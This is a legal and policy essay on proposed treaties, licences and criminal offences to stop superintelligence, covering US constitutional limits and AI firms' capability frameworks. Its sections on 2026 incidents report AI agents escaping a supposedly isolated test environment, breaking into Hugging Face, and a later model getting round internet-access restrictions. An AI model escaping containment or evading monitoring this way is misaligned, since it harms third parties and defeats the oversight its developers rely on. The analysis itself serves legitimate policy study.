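The agreement would also restrict research, including work on better ways to train general-purpose models, training across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would classify such work as controlled, which governments would monitor, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Each country would choose its own penalties, provided they were proportionate and strong enough to deter. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place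 auditors inside companies. The authors think this monitoring is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

They acknowledge several problems. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be hard to find, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without attracting attention. Existing models would also keep running. In August 2025 the authors judged that these did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. If later models could, governments would have to monitor what AI systems were being asked to do, which is harder and more intrusive than checking whether someone is training one. The agreement would therefore achieve less the longer governments took to adopt it.

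A country suspected of cheating would have to open a site within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, so under the draft's wording either could veto an inspection of its own territory, a problem the paper does not discuss. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers.

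### The presumption that replaces intent

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the same training limits. Both drafts forbid countries to develop superintelligence or to seek to develop it. Proving that a developer seeks it would normally require evidence of purpose, such as internal plans, which a careful developer would not write down. Under both drafts, therefore, AI development that breaks the training limits without explicit authorisation from the international agency "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

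The accuser therefore needs to prove only the amount of training and the lack of permission. Neither draft says that the developer can rebut the assumption about its aim, so exceeding the training limit without permission in effect counts as having the required aim.

Take a hospital group that uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on medical scans. It has no interest in superintelligence and could show a court thousands of pages to prove it, but those pages would be irrelevant. Its useful replies are narrower:

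- It could produce an authorisation. Both drafts allow exceptions for medical technology, although the treaty draft requires two-thirds of a 15-member council to agree.
- It could dispute the count and argue that the run was actually below the limit.
- For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the treaty draft treats 30 days of silence from the agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. The hospital could rely on that silence if its run had been half the size. Under Scher and colleagues' version it could not, because the inspectors must approve in writing.

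The list does not include honest mistakes. The hospital also cannot make its case internationally, because only governments can use the dispute procedure. It would have to persuade its own government to act for it.

This presumption is much harsher than the EU's, which a developer can rebut and which leads only to further duties. Both drafts let a country take "protective actions", from sabotaging computers to military strikes on data centres, against anyone whose activities are aimed at superintelligence. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, so bombing the hospital would be unlawful. But the presumption treats that aim as established, which makes one of the conditions for an attack easier to meet.

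Countries would have to ban the training in their own law, since nobody would be convicted under the treaty itself. They could do so without the presumption by making it an offence to knowingly train a model above the limit without permission. That offence would be equally easy to prove in most cases and would describe more accurately what the developer did wrong. It would also protect a researcher who had been misled about the size of the training run.

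### Higher caps and personal liability

Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He would also limit the speed at which an AI system may run to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report training above 10^25 FLOP.

His counting rules are stricter than Europe's. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count all the computation that contributed to a model, including the training of any larger model whose output it learned from. In the earlier distillation example, this would raise the student model's total from 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^25, so the developer would have to report it.

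Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. A chip could be designed to block connections to unapproved chips, or to stop working when a licensed amount of computation ran out. This would prevent breaches instead of punishing them, so it would work even against a company that did not fear fines. Aguirre says that many current chips already have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get round current safeguards, and think robust ones would take two to five years to develop.

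For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability. A developer would be strictly liable for harm caused by a system that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply instead if the developer showed that the system was reliably safe or lacked one of these three traits, as a self-driving car with no other abilities would. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in "the most egregious cases".

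The threat of prison could deter executives even if their company could never pay for the harm it caused. However, the proposal leaves open the hard question of whether an executive could be convicted before any harm occurred. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks. He would let judges halt dangerous work and later require licences, with official approval of a safety plan before anyone trained a system strong in all three respects.

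### Licences and forbidden abilities

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposes national regulators with three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. Data centres and cloud providers with capacity above 10^17 operations per second, about 100 H100s, would need another and would have to check who their customers were. Companies building on a licensed model would need a third, which they would receive automatically if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

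The regulator would also enforce four prohibitions, even on models too small to need a licence. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments, or improve other AI systems. Developers would also be barred from building a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that it will not use its dangerous abilities. A company that broke these rules could lose its licences and have its systems deleted, and the regulator could "even criminally pursue" it.

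The safety-case rule is the most workable of the four, because a developer can tell before training whether it has an approved argument. The ban on surpassing human intelligence is much closer to an outcome definition, and reasonable people would disagree about whether a finished model had broken it. The ban on AI improving AI is too broad as written, since it could cover an engineer who uses a coding assistant to fix a bug in training software. The brief doesn't specify what the company must have known or intended in any of these cases. That omission is acceptable in a brief, but a bill such as the one ControlAI produced for the UK in 2026 has to address the question.

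| Proposal | Forbidden act | Trigger | State of mind | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above the limit, or without approval in the monitored range; undeclared chip clusters; banned research | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for existing models); approval from 10^22; more than 16 H100s; official classification of research | Aim presumed if training breaks the limits without authorisation | National penalties; trade sanctions; force as a last resort |
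| If Anyone Builds It | Much the same, with a wider ban on research | Same training and chip limits | Same presumption | Much the same |
| Keep the Future Human | Exceeding the caps; training the most capable systems without approval | 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 operations per second; high autonomy, generality and intelligence | None for civil liability; gross negligence or wilful misconduct for personal liability | Hardware shut-off, injunctions, damages; criminal penalties in the worst cases |
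| ControlAI | Unlicensed training or computing; building systems with forbidden abilities | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 operations per second; four prohibitions at any size | Not stated | Loss of licence, deletion, prosecution |

### Dual use and progress beneath the caps

Critics of compute caps can fairly say that the same research serves good and bad ends. The MIRI paper responds that people could continue to use existing models, and that its proposed agreement encourages research on particular applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. That would protect much useful work, but not all of it. A biologist who found a way to train her protein model with a tenth of the data might also have found a way to train general models with less compute. The agreement would have governments set up secure channels for reporting such accidental discoveries, and she would presumably then be unable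 to publish.

The treaty draft restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Their version would interfere with fewer scientists but leave them less certain about whether their work is restricted, because it is easier to tell that a method is more efficient than to predict what it will lead to.

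Progress in algorithms would soon defeat a cap on training that left research alone, though such a cap would be simpler. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, which sixteen unregistered chips could perform in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

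Aguirre admits that his caps might have to fall or might eventually become irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate risks or capabilities directly. MIRI's proposed agreement would instead slow the progress itself by banning research, which MIRI presents as a regrettable necessity. If MIRI's estimate is even roughly right, a cap without such a ban would last only a few years. But research is the hardest part of the agreement to police. One commenter on the lawyer's essay noted that university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000 about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. He had no advice for preventing superintelligence if it turned out to be that cheap.

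Lowering the limits would help, and both drafts let the agency's head do so immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. A regulator needs that speed, but if national criminal law adopted the new limits automatically, a developer partway through a lawful training run could suddenly be committing a crime. The offence would need at least a notice period or a defence for work already under way.

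### Power in the hands of the enforcer

An authority that can locate every large group of AI chips, read training code and follow researchers from job to job could easily abuse its power. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and transparency.

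Their reply is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is a century away, or impossible, would see a large and certain increase in state power in exchange for protection against a remote danger. Much of their case rests on the claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. That claim is hard to dispute, but the 10% figure is an opinion, and experts differ widely on it.

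The way their agreement distributes power is harder to defend. The United States and China would receive everything the technical body learned, including information about other countries' training runs. They could also amend the agreement by themselves, and the changes would bind everyone else. The treaty draft would distribute power more evenly. Its agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, and any single country could block an amendment. Its 15-member council could approve an inspection by majority vote, so a suspected country could not veto it.

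Those rules might make the treaty too slow for a technology that changes every few months, which may be why the later version gives so much control to two governments. But smaller countries would have little reason to trust it. Under the treaty draft, a country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

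## Constitutional limits on forbidding AI research

MIRI's draft agreement would require governments to stop their scientists from publishing banned AI research. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law to do this, and the courts could strike it down. *Governing AI R&D*, by Alex Mark and Aaron Scher (2025), examines which AI laws would survive a challenge. Scher also co-wrote the MIRI agreement, and both authors favour strong controls, so they had little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

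Two possible instruments for restricting AI research are *approval regulation* and *research classification*. Approval regulation would require a developer to satisfy a regulator before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it online. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors already need similar approval. Research classification would let the government declare certain findings secret, so that publishing them carried the same penalties as publishing other classified information. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never worked for the government.

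Mark and Scher conclude that the main obstacle to research classification is the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. For approval regulation, they expect more trouble from the slow procedures federal agencies must follow to make rules.

### The hydrogen bomb article

American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, a government ban on expression before it occurs. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices said the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

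Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal judge found that the government had met that test. The Progressive, a magazine, had sent the Department of Energy an article about how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The Department replied that much of the article was secret by law, and went to court when the magazine decided to publish anyway. Judge Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the secret parts.

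Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

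Warren's reasoning closely resembles the argument for banning research on superintelligence. A paper on more efficient training would not give anyone a superintelligence, but it could help a laboratory build one sooner, and nobody could reverse human extinction. However, Warren had advantages that a judge in an AI case would lack. Nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, and Congress had already defined the forbidden information in a statute.

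Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. When they wrote in September 2025, they could still say that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the government better evidence that AI agents can attack computer networks, but little evidence about whether a particular research paper would lead to superintelligence.

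The case is also a weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, newspapers published the secret information, the government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979. An AI method that fits into a few pages of code would probably spread much faster than that information did.

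### When is code speech?

In the 1990s, the federal government required licences to export encryption software, and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on his work. A federal court in California agreed that his code was speech, as did the Ninth Circuit, the appeal court for the western states, in 1999. The Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision, as Politech (2000), a mailing list on technology and politics, noted, so the decision is not binding.

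Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing the code, but might need a licence to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score.

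Code also makes a computer do something, and the court considers this later, when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating the code. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the test Martin described, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will directly reduce them. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the encryption rules passed this test, because the government had just changed them.

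In February 2026, the Third Circuit considered a New Jersey law that made it a crime to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to residents without a manufacturer's licence. Judge Krause wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use". *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) reports that the court created a five-factor test for deciding which code the amendment covers. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint gave too little detail about its files for the court to apply the test.

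The Sixth Circuit requires the government to justify restricting source code from the start, while the Third Circuit requires the developer to first show that the code expresses something. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to settle the disagreement. Neither circuit's decision binds the courts in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based.

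Mark and Scher, writing before the Third Circuit's decision, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write algorithms, discuss them and teach them to students. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights serve to instruct a machine. The Third Circuit's decision supports their argument about weights but doesn't settle the matter, because some researchers publish weights so that others can study how a model works, and they could reasonably call that an expressive use.

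### Buying chips, training a model and publishing a method

Buying chips is the easiest of these acts to regulate. The First Amendment does not protect hardware, so a limit on purchases would be ordinary economic regulation and would only need to be rationally related to a legitimate government purpose. A company might compare chips for a language model to paper and ink for a newspaper. That argument would be stronger against a rule aimed at companies whose models gave unwelcome answers than against a limit on cluster size that applied to everyone.

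Running a training job is harder to classify. The company is operating a machine, but it uses code that people wrote, and the model will produce text that people read. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect that text as the speech of the person using the model. A cap of 10^26 operations would be *content-neutral*, meaning it would apply whatever text the model produced, so intermediate scrutiny is probably the strictest test it would face. Preventing a catastrophe should easily count as an important purpose, since courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy. The government might struggle more to show that the cap would directly reduce the danger, because the evidence that models above any particular threshold are dangerous is weak.

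A licence that depended on what a model could output would face a stricter test. If the regulator refused approval because a model produced instructions for making a biological weapon, a court might treat the refusal as a content-based restriction, which would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups even when the support consisted of training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent.

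A licensing scheme that restricts speech also generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. The MIRI treaty draft's 30-day deadline, after which silence from the agency counts as approval, would help with promptness. The burden of proof is more awkward, because ControlAI's proposal and many others would require the developer to prove that its system is safe. Mark and Scher also praise approval regulation for making developers present a safety case, but they don't explain how this fits with the government's burden. The conflict would matter less if courts treated training as conduct, or the rules as content-neutral.

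Publishing a method is the hardest act to forbid because a research paper communicates ideas, and banning it for those ideas is close to the central case of prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect academic research to receive the strongest protection, and commercial work perhaps less. They advise against blanket bans and would classify only findings that pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

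Scientists can keep their own secrets without raising any of these problems. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld results that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But an agreement among competing AI companies would be much harder to maintain, and any researcher could leave it.

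MIRI's plan relies on research bans to keep its compute limits effective, so the difficulty of banning publication is a serious problem for it. Congress has more freedom to control chips than to control research papers.

### Making companies disclose

Reporting duties can raise free-speech questions too, because they compel a company to speak. Elon Musk's xAI challenged a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries gave customers information they could use to compare models. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that he ruled only on emergency relief and did not decide whether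 the law was constitutional.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Even a ruling for California might not protect every reporting duty. Customers cannot compare a model that a company keeps for its own use, so a state would need a different justification for requiring reports about it, most obviously public safety.

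### Can Congress leave the threshold to a regulator?

Agencies can regulate only what Congress has authorised, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made judges stricter about this limit. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges may consider an agency's reading of an unclear statute but must decide for themselves what the statute means. Previously, they had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable.

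Mark and Scher have no doubt that approval regulation for AI would be a major question, and they find that no existing agency has the power to impose it. They also doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting order. The Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, which is very different from limiting what companies may build.

Congress could still let a regulator choose the threshold. If Congress told an agency only to "protect the public from unsafe AI", and the agency then banned training above 10^26 FLOP, a court would probably strike down the ban because Congress had not clearly authorised a cap on training. The ban would be much more likely to survive if the statute authorised the agency to set and revise a limit on training compute, stated the limit's purpose, and listed the factors to consider.

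The agency would also have to justify the threshold with evidence, or a court could reject it as "arbitrary and capricious". Congress doesn't have to meet that standard when it writes a threshold into a statute. A poorly supported threshold is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge in a statute than in a regulation, although a statute is harder to update.

Updating a regulation could take eight months even after the agency has drafted the rule. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important proposed rule, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can then take another 90 days to review the final version. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it would roughly halve in those eight months.

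Collecting the same information from ten or more people or companies requires a separate approval. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 because their total leaves out a final 60-day review. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these procedures. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", but this is risky. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a court blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because it thought the government had misused that exception.

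A regulator would usually have to offer a developer a hearing before withdrawing its licence. The Supreme Court required one in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) before Georgia could suspend the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents. An exception for imminent danger has allowed officials to seize diseased food before hearing from its owner. That exception would probably cover an order to halt a model that was attacking computer networks. Skipping the hearing would be harder to justify if the model had only scored well on a test of dangerous capabilities.

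### Would a developer know it was committing a crime?

A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and it must not leave police and prosecutors free to decide whom to punish. A court can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague.

An offence of "training a model with a dangerous capability" would be vulnerable to this objection. A company might want to train a model to find software flaws, which could help both the people who fix them and criminals. Before training begins, the company needs to know how often the model must succeed, against what kind of target and with how much expert help, to count as dangerous under the law.

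The drafters could make the offence clearer in several ways:

| Offence | Could the developer know before training? | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with a "dangerous capability" | Often not | Which abilities count, and at what level |
| Training with more than 10^26 operations | Yes, if the law explains how to count them | The model may be harmless |
| Training a model that exceeds a set score on a named test | Only by forecasting the score | An honest forecast may be wrong |
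| Knowingly training a model that can carry out a listed attack without expert help | The offence applies only if it knows | Proving what the developer knew |

A law can define what it covers by what a thing can do without being too vague. New Jersey's law covers files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. The trial court held that this gave fair notice, as Krause recounts, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. But anyone can print a file to see whether it produces a gun. Checking whether an AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon is much harder, and part of the test would be dangerous.

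Requiring intent or recklessness can also help a law survive a vagueness challenge, because someone who knows they are doing what the law forbids can hardly claim they had no notice. In the hydrogen bomb case, Warren held that the Atomic Energy Act was not vague. It defined the secret information by subject and applied only to people who had "reason to believe" that disclosure would harm the United States or help a foreign country.

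But the mental element has to concern something definite. A ban on "knowingly developing a dangerous capability" would still leave developers guessing what "dangerous" meant. A much better law would require that the developer knew the model could carry out a listed kind of attack, or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that it could. Juries would still have to judge whether a risk was substantial, but they already do this in ordinary endangerment cases.

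Legislators might prefer to leave the difficult definitions to officials. In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over a different AI law, arguing in part that it left terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" for the Attorney General to define, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Colorado's penalties are civil, and the objection would be stronger if developers faced prison. A binding regulation issued before training began could solve the problem. Informal guidance on a federal crime would be less reliable, because after *Loper Bright* a court could read the statute differently from the agency.

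The Eighth Circuit is reviewing Minnesota's strict-liability law against AI tools that create fake nude images. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the case may settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable. A decision requiring fault would not necessarily apply to limits on buying chips, which restrict no speech. It would be more relevant to an offence of publishing a model or a research method.

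## Capability thresholds and the incidents of 2026

A legislature could define a criminal offence by a test score, for example by making it a crime to train a model that scores above 80% on a named hacking test. The prosecutor would then have to prove the score beyond reasonable doubt, as an element of the offence. Such a law would give developers clearer notice than a ban on "dangerous capabilities", but convicting them would be fair only if the score reliably showed what the model could do.

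AI companies have set capability thresholds in their own frameworks since 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. They are therefore the closest thing to a draft of an offence based on capability.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Each has two thresholds:

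| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction |
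| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Does research at a superhuman level, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

The High and Critical levels differ most in when OpenAI must act. A High model needs security controls during development, but most of its other safeguards can wait until deployment. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. This requirement comes close to a rule against acquiring a dangerous capability.

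It would make a poor criminal statute, though. OpenAI runs automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance, but a high score isn't decisive. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendation. The company may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change, remains more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

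The standard for safeguards is also loose. Models rated High need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this phrase would suit any level of danger. A company can reasonably leave itself room for judgement in its own policy, but if criminal law used the same standard, a prosecutor could hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company's holistic judgement was wrong.

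### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a stricter trigger. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic soon had difficulty specifying which tests would set off that trigger. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A legislature would find it even harder to specify tests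 in advance, because it works far more slowly than a company board.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate research:

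- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

These conditions depend on facts about other companies, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it often won't know them. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments. That is a little harsh, because Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy and, by its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes hard to keep gives the public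 limited protection. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

California's SB 53 fines large developers for ignoring their own frameworks, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose in May. A commitment to halt that appears only in a company's voluntary policy may therefore be unenforceable.

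Companies still sometimes pause without having promised to. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on TechCrunch. The company said no safety incident had prompted the decision.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in a supposedly isolated environment when AI agents running on them escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents acted on their own, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The breach moved legislators in a way that test scores had not, because they could point to a real victim.

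OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time, and Astra, the first to receive that rating, was not involved in the incidents. A law that applied only above the Critical threshold would therefore have missed the models that broke into a real company. The more immediate failures were in containment and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. A regulatory offence of failing to contain and monitor powerful models would have fitted these facts much better than an offence of possessing one.

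Whether a law passed in response to the intrusion would still come before harm depends on which harm it aims to prevent. The intrusion was itself a harm, and a person who deliberately did the same thing would have committed a crime. But it was tiny compared with the severe harm in OpenAI's framework. If the law is meant to prevent attacks on power grids, the breach was a warning. Gabriel Weil would also use modest accidents like this one to make developers pay for the larger risk they had taken.

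California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its testing, and that this failure created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the Hugging Face breach the predictable result of putting growth before safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

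The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). Most of the remedy would govern OpenAI's future conduct, though the evidence comes from past events. If the lawsuit succeeds, a court could control how a company trains and tests models even without a statute written for AI. But the state would have a much weaker case against a developer whose model had scored just as highly and never escaped.

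The breach also affects what prosecutors could prove in future. A later case could allege recklessness even if nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. Bonta claims that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. Ignoring those signs would support a finding of subjective recklessness, while missing them would suggest negligence. After July 2026, though, an executive at any leading AI company would struggle to claim ignorance of the general danger.

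### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. The company restarted the large run on 28 August. It said its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

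OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. Stronger evidence came from expert-led assessments, in which it found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities, and other defenders would get access later. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate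 work, including tasks unrelated to security.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. Some work on Astra continued throughout August under the new controls. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate, so it could comply without stopping completely. The framework also does not make clear whether a halt should begin when OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level or when OpenAI confirms that level, and in this case those dates were 25 days apart.

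A gap of 25 days would matter more in a criminal law than in a company policy, because it could determine whether someone goes to prison. If the offence were training a model with Critical capabilities, Astra might have reached that threshold days or weeks before anyone measured it, and the staff working on it in that period would have been committing a crime without knowing. Requiring proof of knowledge would protect them, but lawyers would then argue over whether "cannot rule out" amounts to knowing. Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability would be enough, but a company can be unable to rule something out without thinking it highly probable.

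A complete ban at the Critical level would also have stopped useful work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a specialised hacking model to a small group of vetted customers in November. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. A law against possessing such a model would need to allow this kind of work through a licence or an exception, as the laws on plutonium and dangerous pathogens already do.

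The better safeguards did not prevent another escape. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in training got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A company could therefore technically obey an official order very quickly, which is encouraging for the emergency shutdown powers that some bills in Congress would create.

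### Why the same model can pass one test and fail another

A test result depends partly on how hard the tester tries. OpenAI tests models at their highest settings, with the best available supporting software, using versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests. It still treats each result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model. A developer could test a model in January without finding a forbidden ability, and someone else could demonstrate that ability in June using the same weights and better software. If possessing the ability were an offence, the developer might already have been committing it when the January test found nothing.

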